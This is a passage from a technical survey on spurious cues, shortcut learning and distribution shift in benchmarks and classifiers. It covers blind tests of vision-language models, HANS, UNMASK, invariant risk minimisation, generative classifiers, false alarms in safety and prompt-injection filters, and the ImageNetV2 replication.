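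Language models can also answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the options from three datasets and withheld the questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. The paper considers three explanations. One is that the models had memorised the tests, but the researchers found no evidence of this. Another is that the options contain clues, either singly, such as the word "always", or as a group, such as one odd number among even ones. The third is that the models work out the question from the options and then answer it. This takes some knowledge and reasoning, so a high options-only score does not always mean that a model used a crude trick.

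### From leaks in the data to faults in a model

A dataset can contain spurious cues even when a model that sees only part of each input does poorly on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. The class could be worked out only from both words together, so no test that withheld the premise or the hypothesis could detect the cue. The table shows one way to do this, with invented code words.

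| | Hypothesis has "red" | Hypothesis has "green" | Hypothesis has "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has "oak" | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has "elm" | neutral | contradiction | entailment |
| Premise has "ash" | contradiction | entailment | neutral |

Every row and every column contains each class once, as in the exclusive-or rule but with three values instead of two. If all nine pairs are equally common, a model given only one sentence can do no better than chance, but a model given both can label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence.

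Even if a model can classify examples from the hypothesis alone, a model that also sees the premise may not rely on the same cues. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They took examples that a partial-input model had classified correctly and edited the withheld part so that the correct class changed. Full-input models could still use the edited context, even when the other sentence contained a strong cue for the original class.

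*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) replaced one part of the input with the corresponding part of a different example and checked whether the model's answer changed. Across ten datasets, including some for reading comprehension and some that pair pictures with text, how much models relied on the remaining part depended mainly on the dataset. One language model, GPT-3, became less sensitive to changes in the replaced part as more worked examples were added to its prompt, although its test accuracy improved.

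Both studies had to change the input to find out what the model was using. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests models that look for the mistake in a record of an AI agent's actions. It moves one cue elsewhere in the record and leaves the mistake where it was, so only the cue can account for a changed answer.

### The mirage score and the missing correction for chance

Researchers now run the same kind of test on models that answer questions about pictures. In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues reported in *Mirage* that models often described pictures that nobody had sent. When asked for the number plate in a missing photograph, Gemini-3-Pro gave one and said it was from Texas. On average across 20 kinds of question, all the models tested described the missing picture without expressing any doubt more than 60% of the time.

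The team then ran four leading models on six benchmarks with and without the images. They defined a mirage score for each model and benchmark:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was highest for the medical ones.

The mirage score formula does not subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. If a model scores 50% on a four-option test with the images and 25% without them, it is only guessing without the images, yet its mirage score is 0.5. On a yes-or-no test, a model with 70% accuracy with the images would have a mirage score of 0.71 if it guessed without them. One of the six benchmarks, the radiology test VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions.

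If c is the accuracy of guessing, subtracting it from both figures gives

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images} - c}{\text{accuracy with images} - c}$$

After this correction, guessing among four options scores zero. Asadi and colleagues publish enough counts to apply it to three models. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Guessing is right 25% of the time on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, and 20% of the time on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark.

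| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

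The correction lowers every score, but models can still answer many questions without the withheld input. This is surprising for MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could answer.

Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. Chance weakens this claim too, because a guesser starts at 50% on a yes-or-no test and images can add at most another 50 points. The published counts also contain exceptions. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, it scored 32.1% and gained 36.7 points. These counts come from the paper's filtering experiment, which may have used separate runs.

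That experiment removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. But if three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option questions, so much of the removal could have been due to luck.

The remaining questions resemble the Hard subset of SNLI, since the models answered all of them incorrectly without the images. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions but only 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, where guessing among five options would give 20%. One possible reason is that it often repeated its wrong text-based answer even when given the microscope image. But difficult or mislabelled questions would also collect in such a subset, so the low score doesn't prove that explanation.

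### Counting the questions that models answer blind

The wording of a blind test can also affect the score. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in most categories when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. They take this as a sign that the model works in two different ways, though they did not examine its internal states. The drop in accuracy makes blind scores from differently worded tests hard to compare.

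Two later studies have results that seem to conflict on how often models can answer without seeing the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave five models 4,751 questions without the images. For 2,190 of the questions (46%), at least one model answered correctly. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested a single model, GPT-6-astra, on 522 tasks about photographs and videos. Without seeing the photographs or videos, it solved only four tasks on all three attempts.

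Much of the 46% is chance. The probability that at least one of five guessers picks the right answer from k options is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^5$$

which is 76% for four options and 97% for yes-or-no questions. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that guessing would have flagged 69.9% of their multiple-choice questions and 96.9% of their yes-or-no questions. The models flagged fewer, 61.0% and 86.2%, partly because they sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. Five guessers would therefore have flagged about 2,110 questions, or 44% of the total, without getting any of the other questions right. Those other questions are open-ended and have no fixed options, so the 17.5% that the models flagged there is better evidence of a leak.

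Average accuracy by question source is also more informative than the overall count. The table shows it in per cent for six of the ten sources, using only questions that a model answered under both conditions.

| Source | Mostly | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | open-ended | 12 | 89 |
| InfographicVQA | open-ended | 34 | 88 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | yes-or-no | 31 | 67 |
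| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | multiple-choice | 61 | 74 |
| MicroVQA | multiple-choice | 57 | 60 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | multiple-choice | 41 | 43 |

The images added almost nothing on MedXpertQA-MM, yet Gemini-3-Pro gained 40 points from the same benchmark's images. A small gain can mean that the questions don't need the images, but it can also mean that the model is bad at reading them or had too little room to reason. Ahmed and colleagues limited most of their models to 128 tokens of output, about a hundred words.

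Guo and colleagues designed their benchmark to be hard to guess, with no answer options and a checklist that each answer must satisfy in full. GPT-6-astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. It passed 67 tasks blind at least once, often on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it. If coin flips had produced all these passes, the model would have passed about nine or ten of the 67 tasks three times. It did so on only four, so there is little sign of a fixed set of tasks that it can solve blind.

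However, the blind prompt told the model not to guess if it lacked information, so the 6.6% may underestimate how much the text reveals. One question mentioned a "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing and asked what had caused it. The model correctly answered "a flash flood" and invented uprooted trees as evidence.

### Training a blind model on the test set

A blind test of an existing model shows what that model can already answer, but it can miss patterns that a model would learn from more questions of the same kind. To look for these patterns, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 ReXVQA questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The comparison favors the small model because its rivals had not trained on the benchmark's questions, but the result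 still shows that many of the answers can be inferred from the wording and the options.

Most multimodal benchmarks come without a training set, so Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, train on the test questions. They divide the questions at random into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four parts, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this with each part as the test set, so no model is tested on questions it trained on.

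They then subtract the same model's score before this training. Questions the model could already answer from prior knowledge count towards both scores, so the difference estimates what it learned from the other test questions. The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B, a language model. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability, in per cent, that the model gives to the right option.

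| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (spatial questions about images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains use question templates, which make regular patterns likely. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that mention one. The untrained model scored about 25% on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so an ordinary blind test would not have distinguished them. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench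 questions.

MMMU, the benchmark from which MMMU-Pro was developed, shows the opposite pattern. Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from its questions, yet GPT-4o, a larger model, answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining. That knowledge could include general facts, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or memorized parts of the benchmark, and the subtraction doesn't separate the two.

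The separation is also less exact than the table suggests. The MMMU difference was +5.4 instead of −0.7 when measured by whether the model's top choice was right. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often failed to name an option and was given credit as if it had guessed. Without that credit, the difference would have been 18.4 points, but some of it would only have reflected learning the answer format. A question can also make others about the same scene easier to answer, although keeping such questions together reduced the VSI-Bench difference only from 17.9 to 17.0.

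Models that are given the videos can learn the same patterns. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score with the videos rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1, but its score without them also rose by 18.8, from 25.9 to 44.7. Most of the apparent progress in spatial reasoning therefore didn't depend on the videos.

They then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions whose answers were easiest to predict from statistics about the other answers. The trained model's score fell to 32.0 without video and 48.7 with it, so the gap between them widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing as many questions at random left the gap unchanged. A text-only model cannot find shortcuts that involve the picture, such as the source tag on the PASCAL VOC horse photos.

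## Text classifiers that rely on single words and phrases

Some cues in natural language inference (NLI) depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. Word overlap is one such cue, because a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words usually follows from it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set for checking whether models rely on overlap. HANS targets three rules of thumb that usually work on MultiNLI.

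| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

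McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that fit the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. The two groups together make up less than 1% of the training set, so the exceptions hardly affect scores on an ordinary test. In HANS, by contrast, the hypothesis does not follow from the premise in half of the pairs.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The three middle columns cover only pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

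| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 52.4 |
| RoBERTa | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 74.5 |

A model that always answered "entailment" would score 50% on HANS, and BERT gave that answer for nearly every pair. HANS's sentences come from templates and look unlike those in MultiNLI, but that alone doesn't explain BERT's errors, because guessing would give at least 50% on the non-entailment pairs. RoBERTa, which has nearly the same architecture but was trained on about ten times as much text, did better, which suggests that pretraining can weaken a shortcut. These scores do not show how current language models would do.

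Scores also vary between training runs. For a 2020 paper, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

### Planted words, styles and names

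HANS tests heuristics that its makers already suspected. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), Zhou, Tang and colleagues instead planted three kinds of cues in the training data. An occurrence shortcut ties a class to a word, its synonyms or any member of a category, such as country names. A style shortcut ties it to a way of writing, such as formal language or an imitation of a particular author. A concept shortcut ties it to a subject the text discusses, such as a beer's aroma when the task is to predict its taste rating. The team found that ordinary language models, large language models and models designed for robustness were all susceptible.

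More recent experiments use cues that already carry meaning for a pretrained model. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite film reviews in Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English. When 90% of the positive training reviews were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were Shakespearean, BERT's worst-group accuracy was about 27%.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues trained a single layer on top of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to classify film reviews. They planted an actor's name in only 5% of the training reviews. Morgan Freeman's name usually accompanied praise, and Adam Sandler's usually accompanied criticism. The model correctly classified 75.9% of unaltered reviews, 87.0% of reviews in which the name's usual association matched the sentiment, and 57.4% of reviews in which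 it didn't.

### How UNMASK finds and checks cues

Ravuru and Srivastava propose UNMASK, a method that searches for cues already in a dataset and then checks whether a trained classifier uses them.

1. A language model (GPT-4o) reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The program runs these tests on 5,000 labeled examples and keeps patterns that are associated with a class. The association has to hold again on examples set aside for checking.
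3. For each remaining pattern, the program looks at examples that contain it but belong to a different class. If the classifier chooses the associated class unusually often there, the pattern goes on to the last step.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct class the same. The code confirms the removal, and a second language model checks the class. The pattern counts as a cause if the rewriting significantly lowers the probability that the classifier gives to the associated class.

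On MultiNLI, filtering reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns. The final check confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of the class are three times as high when the pattern is present.

| Pattern | Class | Odds ratio | Change in probability after removal (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
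| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise; "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong correlation in the data does not mean that a model uses it, but the last row, which they cite, is poor evidence for it. Its estimated effect is almost as large as that of negation, which the check confirmed with 421 examples. The last row had only 27 examples, and by the paper's calculation, a test that small had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The differences between the two models are more convincing, since RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less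 than three points for the three patterns that only BERT used.

When GPT-4o rewrites an example that contains several patterns, it removes them together, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of each. Removing word overlap also means paraphrasing much of a sentence, which might make even a model that understood both sentences less sure that one follows from the other. A person who checked 50 of the rewritten NLI pairs found that 45 had clearly kept their class.

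These problems matter more on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not and annotated for mentions of eight demographic groups. The check confirmed all ten patterns there. Removing religious, racial or sexual identity terms lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points, but those rewrites may also have removed insults. The largest change, about 67 points, came from removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier that responds to them is using a core feature.

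Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar argument about film reviews, where the check confirmed none of the 13 patterns it tested. The patterns were words such as "terrible" and "excellent", which the researchers regard as expressions of sentiment itself. UNMASK can therefore test whether a cue affects the answer, but a person has to judge whether the cue is spurious. UNMASK also misses cues that a line of code cannot detect, such as style or topic.

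The best method for retraining BERT to rely less on the confirmed patterns raised its HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. RoBERTa scored 74.5% without such retraining.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, does not require anyone to name the cue. It needs training data from several environments, such as different websites, in which the cue is reliable to different degrees. The usual version minimises

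$$\sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here R is the average loss in environment e, Φ is the classifier's score, and w is a multiplier fixed at 1. The second term is the squared slope of the loss with respect to w. It is zero if no rescaling of the scores would lower the loss in that environment. λ sets the weight of this term.

Suppose a shortcut is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. A classifier that uses only this shortcut and learns from the pooled data will be 80% confident, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. Its losses in the two environments add up to 1.00, compared with 1.39 for guessing, so ordinary training (ERM) adopts the shortcut. With λ = 100, the penalty adds 3.84, so guessing has the lower total. The penalty is zero for a core feature that is equally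 reliable in both environments.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested this by predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, what a news article was about, and whether a film plot was a thriller or a romance. They created shortcuts in three ways and reversed them in the test data. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with ERM before the arrow and IRM after it.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
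|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words that depend on the class | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Inserted words that depend on a hidden factor affecting the class | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selecting examples by star rating or length | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases. On data with the original correlations, it cost between 2 and 12 points.

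Wrong training labels account for part of IRM's advantage. The researchers deliberately mislabeled 20% of the training examples for the class-dependent words, which made the core features less reliable. In separate runs on news articles, IRM scored 80.2% and ERM 41.0% with this much label noise, but ERM led 80.7% to 73.3% with clean labels. Those runs also cast doubt on the middle row of the table, because ERM beat IRM by two to five points with the hidden factor in all 12 combinations of task and label noise, although the paper says that IRM consistently won. The researchers used the same runs to choose λ, comparing accuracy on shifted data that a developer would not normally have.

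The method also worked on a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. The researchers strengthened the correlation by resampling the training data, reversed it in the test data, and mislabeled 25% of the training examples. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are very similar, it rose from 8% to 47%, still slightly worse than guessing.

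On the reviews with actors' names, a strong penalty raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% when the name was misleading but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on unaltered reviews. It also overcorrected. Inserting Adam Sandler's name into positive reviews now made the classifier about five points more accurate on them. With a tenth of that penalty, overall accuracy was slightly higher than with ERM, but the names still had a large effect.

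IRM cannot detect a shortcut that is equally reliable in every environment. It can also reject useful features if their relation to the class changes between environments. Dranker, He and Belinkov found in 2021 that IRM helped little when they used MultiNLI's genres as environments, and more when they built environments that differed in a known bias. A developer may therefore need to know the cue to divide the data usefully. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only the last layer of their model, so their results may not apply to language models trained in full.

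### Generative classifiers

The classifiers described so far in this section are discriminative, meaning that they learn the probability of a class given the text. A generative classifier learns what texts of each class are like and chooses the class that best explains the input:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\; p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

Developers can train a language model on examples that each begin with their class label. To classify a comment, they run the model once with each label and compare the probabilities it gives to the comment's words.

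Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative classification protects against shortcuts because the model still has to predict every word, which prevents gradient starvation. Across five datasets, their generative classifiers did better than discriminative ones on the worst group or on shifted data. On Waterbirds, with every classifier trained from scratch, the generative classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for empirical risk minimization, and its average accuracy was also higher.

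Kasa and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for text. Li and colleagues used only one text dataset, CivilComments, which Kasa and colleagues also tested. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of models that both teams trained from scratch. A "label-last" model is a language model that reads the comment and then predicts the label as if it were the next word.

| Study and model | Parameters (millions) | Average | Worst group |
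|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, discriminative encoder | 67 | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| Li and colleagues, label-last | 42 | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| Li and colleagues, generative | 42 | 79.8 | 61.4 |
| Kasa and colleagues, discriminative encoder | 30 | 91.7 | 43.3 |
| Kasa and colleagues, label-last | 30 | 91.6 | 52.9 |
| Kasa and colleagues, generative | 30 | 89.7 | 27.1 |
| Kasa and colleagues, generative | 120 | 90.0 | 36.7 |

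Always answering "not toxic" would be right for about 89% of the comments, so the generative classifier with 79.8% average accuracy must call many harmless comments toxic. Calling more comments toxic tends to raise accuracy on the worst group, because a classifier that rarely answers "toxic" does worst on toxic comments. Li and colleagues selected their models by class-balanced accuracy, which gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight, while Kasa and colleagues used a score that depends mostly on harmless comments. This difference could explain much of the disagreement, though neither team tested it. When Li and colleagues trained a discriminative encoder on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, it reached 58.1% accuracy on the worst group and still averaged 90.1%.

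Kasa and colleagues also report 0% worst-group accuracy for their smallest generative model. Its other scores match those of a classifier that always answers "not toxic", so the model failed to learn the task, and the 0% score is not evidence of a demographic shortcut.

The two studies' results differ by as much as the effect in dispute. Label-last models had almost the same average accuracy in both studies, but their worst-group accuracy differed by more than 17 points. Pretrained BERT's worst-group accuracy was 44.8% in Kasa and colleagues' study and 59.0% in Ravuru and Srivastava's. Kasa and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed.

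Both teams also ran experiments on artificial data with a core feature, a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, and noise. Li and colleagues compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method. Discriminant analysis ignored the shortcut when the core feature had almost no noise, but did worse than logistic regression when the core feature was noisier. Kasa and colleagues object that discriminant analysis can be solved with a formula and suits this kind of data unusually well. They compared a generative and a discriminative neural network of nearly equal size, trained in the same way, and the discriminative one did better throughout.

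Bayes' rule helps explain why neither approach is always better. A generative and a discriminative model that both learned the data perfectly would give the same class probabilities, so any advantage of one approach must come from how it errs when it has learned imperfectly. When Kasa and colleagues added many noise inputs, their generative network did almost no better than guessing, probably because it had to model all of them. Even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut in the noisier version of the data that Li and colleagues used. A classifier that used only the core feature would misclassify 4.8% of those examples. Adding the shortcut lowers the error to 2.5% overall but raises it to 16% where the shortcut is wrong.

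The rewritten film reviews provide some further evidence against generative classifiers. With a 90% correlation between style and sentiment, worst-group accuracy was near zero for a generative GPT-2 and about 27% for BERT. However, GPT-2 also did worse when style and sentiment were unrelated, so the correlation doesn't explain the whole gap. Kasa and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models, but GPT-2's figure cannot come from the randomly styled test set they describe, because near-zero accuracy on one of four roughly equal groups would limit the average to about 75%.

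### False alarms in safety filters

Chatbot developers use text classifiers as safety filters, which block requests or answers they classify as unsafe. A filter that relies on the word "kill" may block a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) studied how single phrases affect several filters. They gradually revealed harmless-looking and suspicious parts of a prompt and recorded each filter's estimate of how likely the prompt was to be unsafe. In their example, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdicts of the conventional filters, which were very confident even when it was misleading.

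Their own filter, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of a text and measures how well a language model can restore them when given the label "safe" and when given the label "unsafe". It produced fewer false alarms than the filters it was compared with on harmless prompts that contain suspicious cues. This result does not settle the dispute over generative classifiers, because LLaDA-Guard is also trained with a loss that directly rewards separating the two labels, and it uses a different kind of language model from the other filters.

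In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied filters that detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. Harmless writing about computer security often resembles such text. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, and a perfect score is 1. But the detector wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts that the researchers took from public collections.

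No threshold gave any of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on these prompts. Adding harmless examples that resembled attacks to the training set nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts written in the same way, but many remained on the public prompts. The detectors may have learned to recognise the added kind of exception without learning what makes a text an attack. Shire and Kim chose the public prompts because they were difficult, so the figure of a third does not estimate how often such filters block ordinary requests.

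## Error rates when the test data come from a new source

One of Shire and Kim's detectors did very well on ordinary test data but much worse on prompts from public collections, although nobody had planted a cue in those prompts. Data from a new source can differ from the training data in three main ways.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct class of any given input stays the same. A wildlife camera in a new forest photographs animals from a different angle and in different light, but the correct class for a photo of a deer is still "deer".

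A change in group proportions alters how common each group is, but not what its examples are like. Suppose a toxicity filter misclassifies 40% of comments that mention a religion and 5% of other comments. If the share of comments that mention a religion rises from 5% to 30%, the filter's average error rate rises from 6.75% to 15.5%, even though its error rate on each group stays the same.

The relation between input and class can also change. If moderators on a second website count all swearing as toxic and those on the first did not, the same comment can have different correct labels on the two sites, so even a perfect classifier for the first site will make errors on the second.

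These categories overlap when a classifier uses only part of the input. Adding more ducks on lawns to Waterbirds, for example, would change the group proportions and weaken the relation between background and class. The bird would still determine the class, but a classifier that used only the background would be affected as if the task itself had changed. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives an example of each effect. A model trained on people with black hair became less confident when everyone in the test pictures had grey hair. The model's predictions reversed when the test data reversed the link between gender and hair colour.

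### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to keep all these differences as small as possible. They collected new pictures from the photo site Flickr, one of ImageNet's original sources, uploaded in about the same period as the original pictures. Crowd workers saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained pictures from the original test set, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for both the new and the original pictures.

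ImageNetV2 is a test set of 10,000 new pictures, ten for each ImageNet class. The pictures for each class were sampled to match the originals' distribution of selection frequencies, where a picture's selection frequency is the share of human labelers who said it belonged to the class. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. The most accurate model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

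Chance can't explain a drop this large, because the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is at most about one point. Each extra point on the original test set came with about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2. This is evidence against overfitting to the original test set, which was a possible cause because researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on it. Such overfitting should have made newer models gain less on the new pictures than on the old ones. The result doesn't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score on the new pictures by the same amount.

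Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. To check this, they drew two more test sets from the same candidate pictures using different selection rules.

| How the pictures were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

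The choice of pictures could therefore change accuracy by 14 points, even though the researchers had checked all three sets for wrong labels. But selection frequency did not explain the 12-point drop on the matched set. The original test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so by that measure the matched set should have been no harder.

### How noisy votes made the new pictures harder

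In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy to the matching. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select a picture, and the best estimate of that share also depends on where the picture came from.

In this invented example, 90% of all workers would select a clear picture and 60% would select an unclear one. ImageNet's pictures have already passed one round of filtering, so 80% of them are clear, compared with 30% of the new candidates. The researchers match pictures that eight out of ten workers selected. A clear picture has a 19.4% chance of being selected by exactly eight of the ten, and an unclear one has a 12.1% chance.

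| | ImageNet | New candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures in the whole collection | 80% | 30% |
| Clear pictures among those with eight votes | 86.5% | 40.7% |
| True selection frequency of those with eight votes | 86% | 72% |
| Accuracy of a classifier that gets 95% of clear and 60% of unclear pictures right | 90% | 74% |

The two sets of pictures have identical votes, but the classifier is 16 points less accurate on the new ones. More votes per picture would reduce the bias. Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a simple model in which the true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, with parameters α + 1 and β for ImageNet and α and β for the candidates. After matching on n votes, the share of the new test set that follows the intended distribution is

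$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

and the rest follows the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. With α = β = 2, ten votes give a share of 71% and 40 votes give 91%.

The team then collected 40 new votes per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new pictures were less clear. Both figures are higher than in the first study, partly because this team screened its workers. The researchers also reanalysed the original votes to rule out the new procedure as the cause. Matching on five votes instead of ten increased the drop in accuracy from 12 to 14 points, as the explanation predicts.

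Reweighting ImageNetV2 to match the new selection frequencies reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies estimated from forty votes are still noisy, and two statistical corrections for that noise reduced the drop further, to 4.6 and 3.6 points, the latter with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Better measurements alone therefore remove about half of the drop, and the claim that selection bias explains most of it depends partly on the corrections.

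The classifiers still have a weakness that people may not share. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. This is possible even if the ImageNetV2 pictures have lower selection frequencies, because a crowd worker looking at a grid may pass over a picture that a trained person would classify correctly.

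### Accuracy on the line

The models kept nearly the same ranking on ImageNetV2, and their accuracy on it was almost a linear function of their accuracy on the original test set. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for this pattern in other data in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks. The table shows how closely the models followed a straight line, with an R² of 1 meaning a perfect fit.

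| Original data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new set of similar pictures | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
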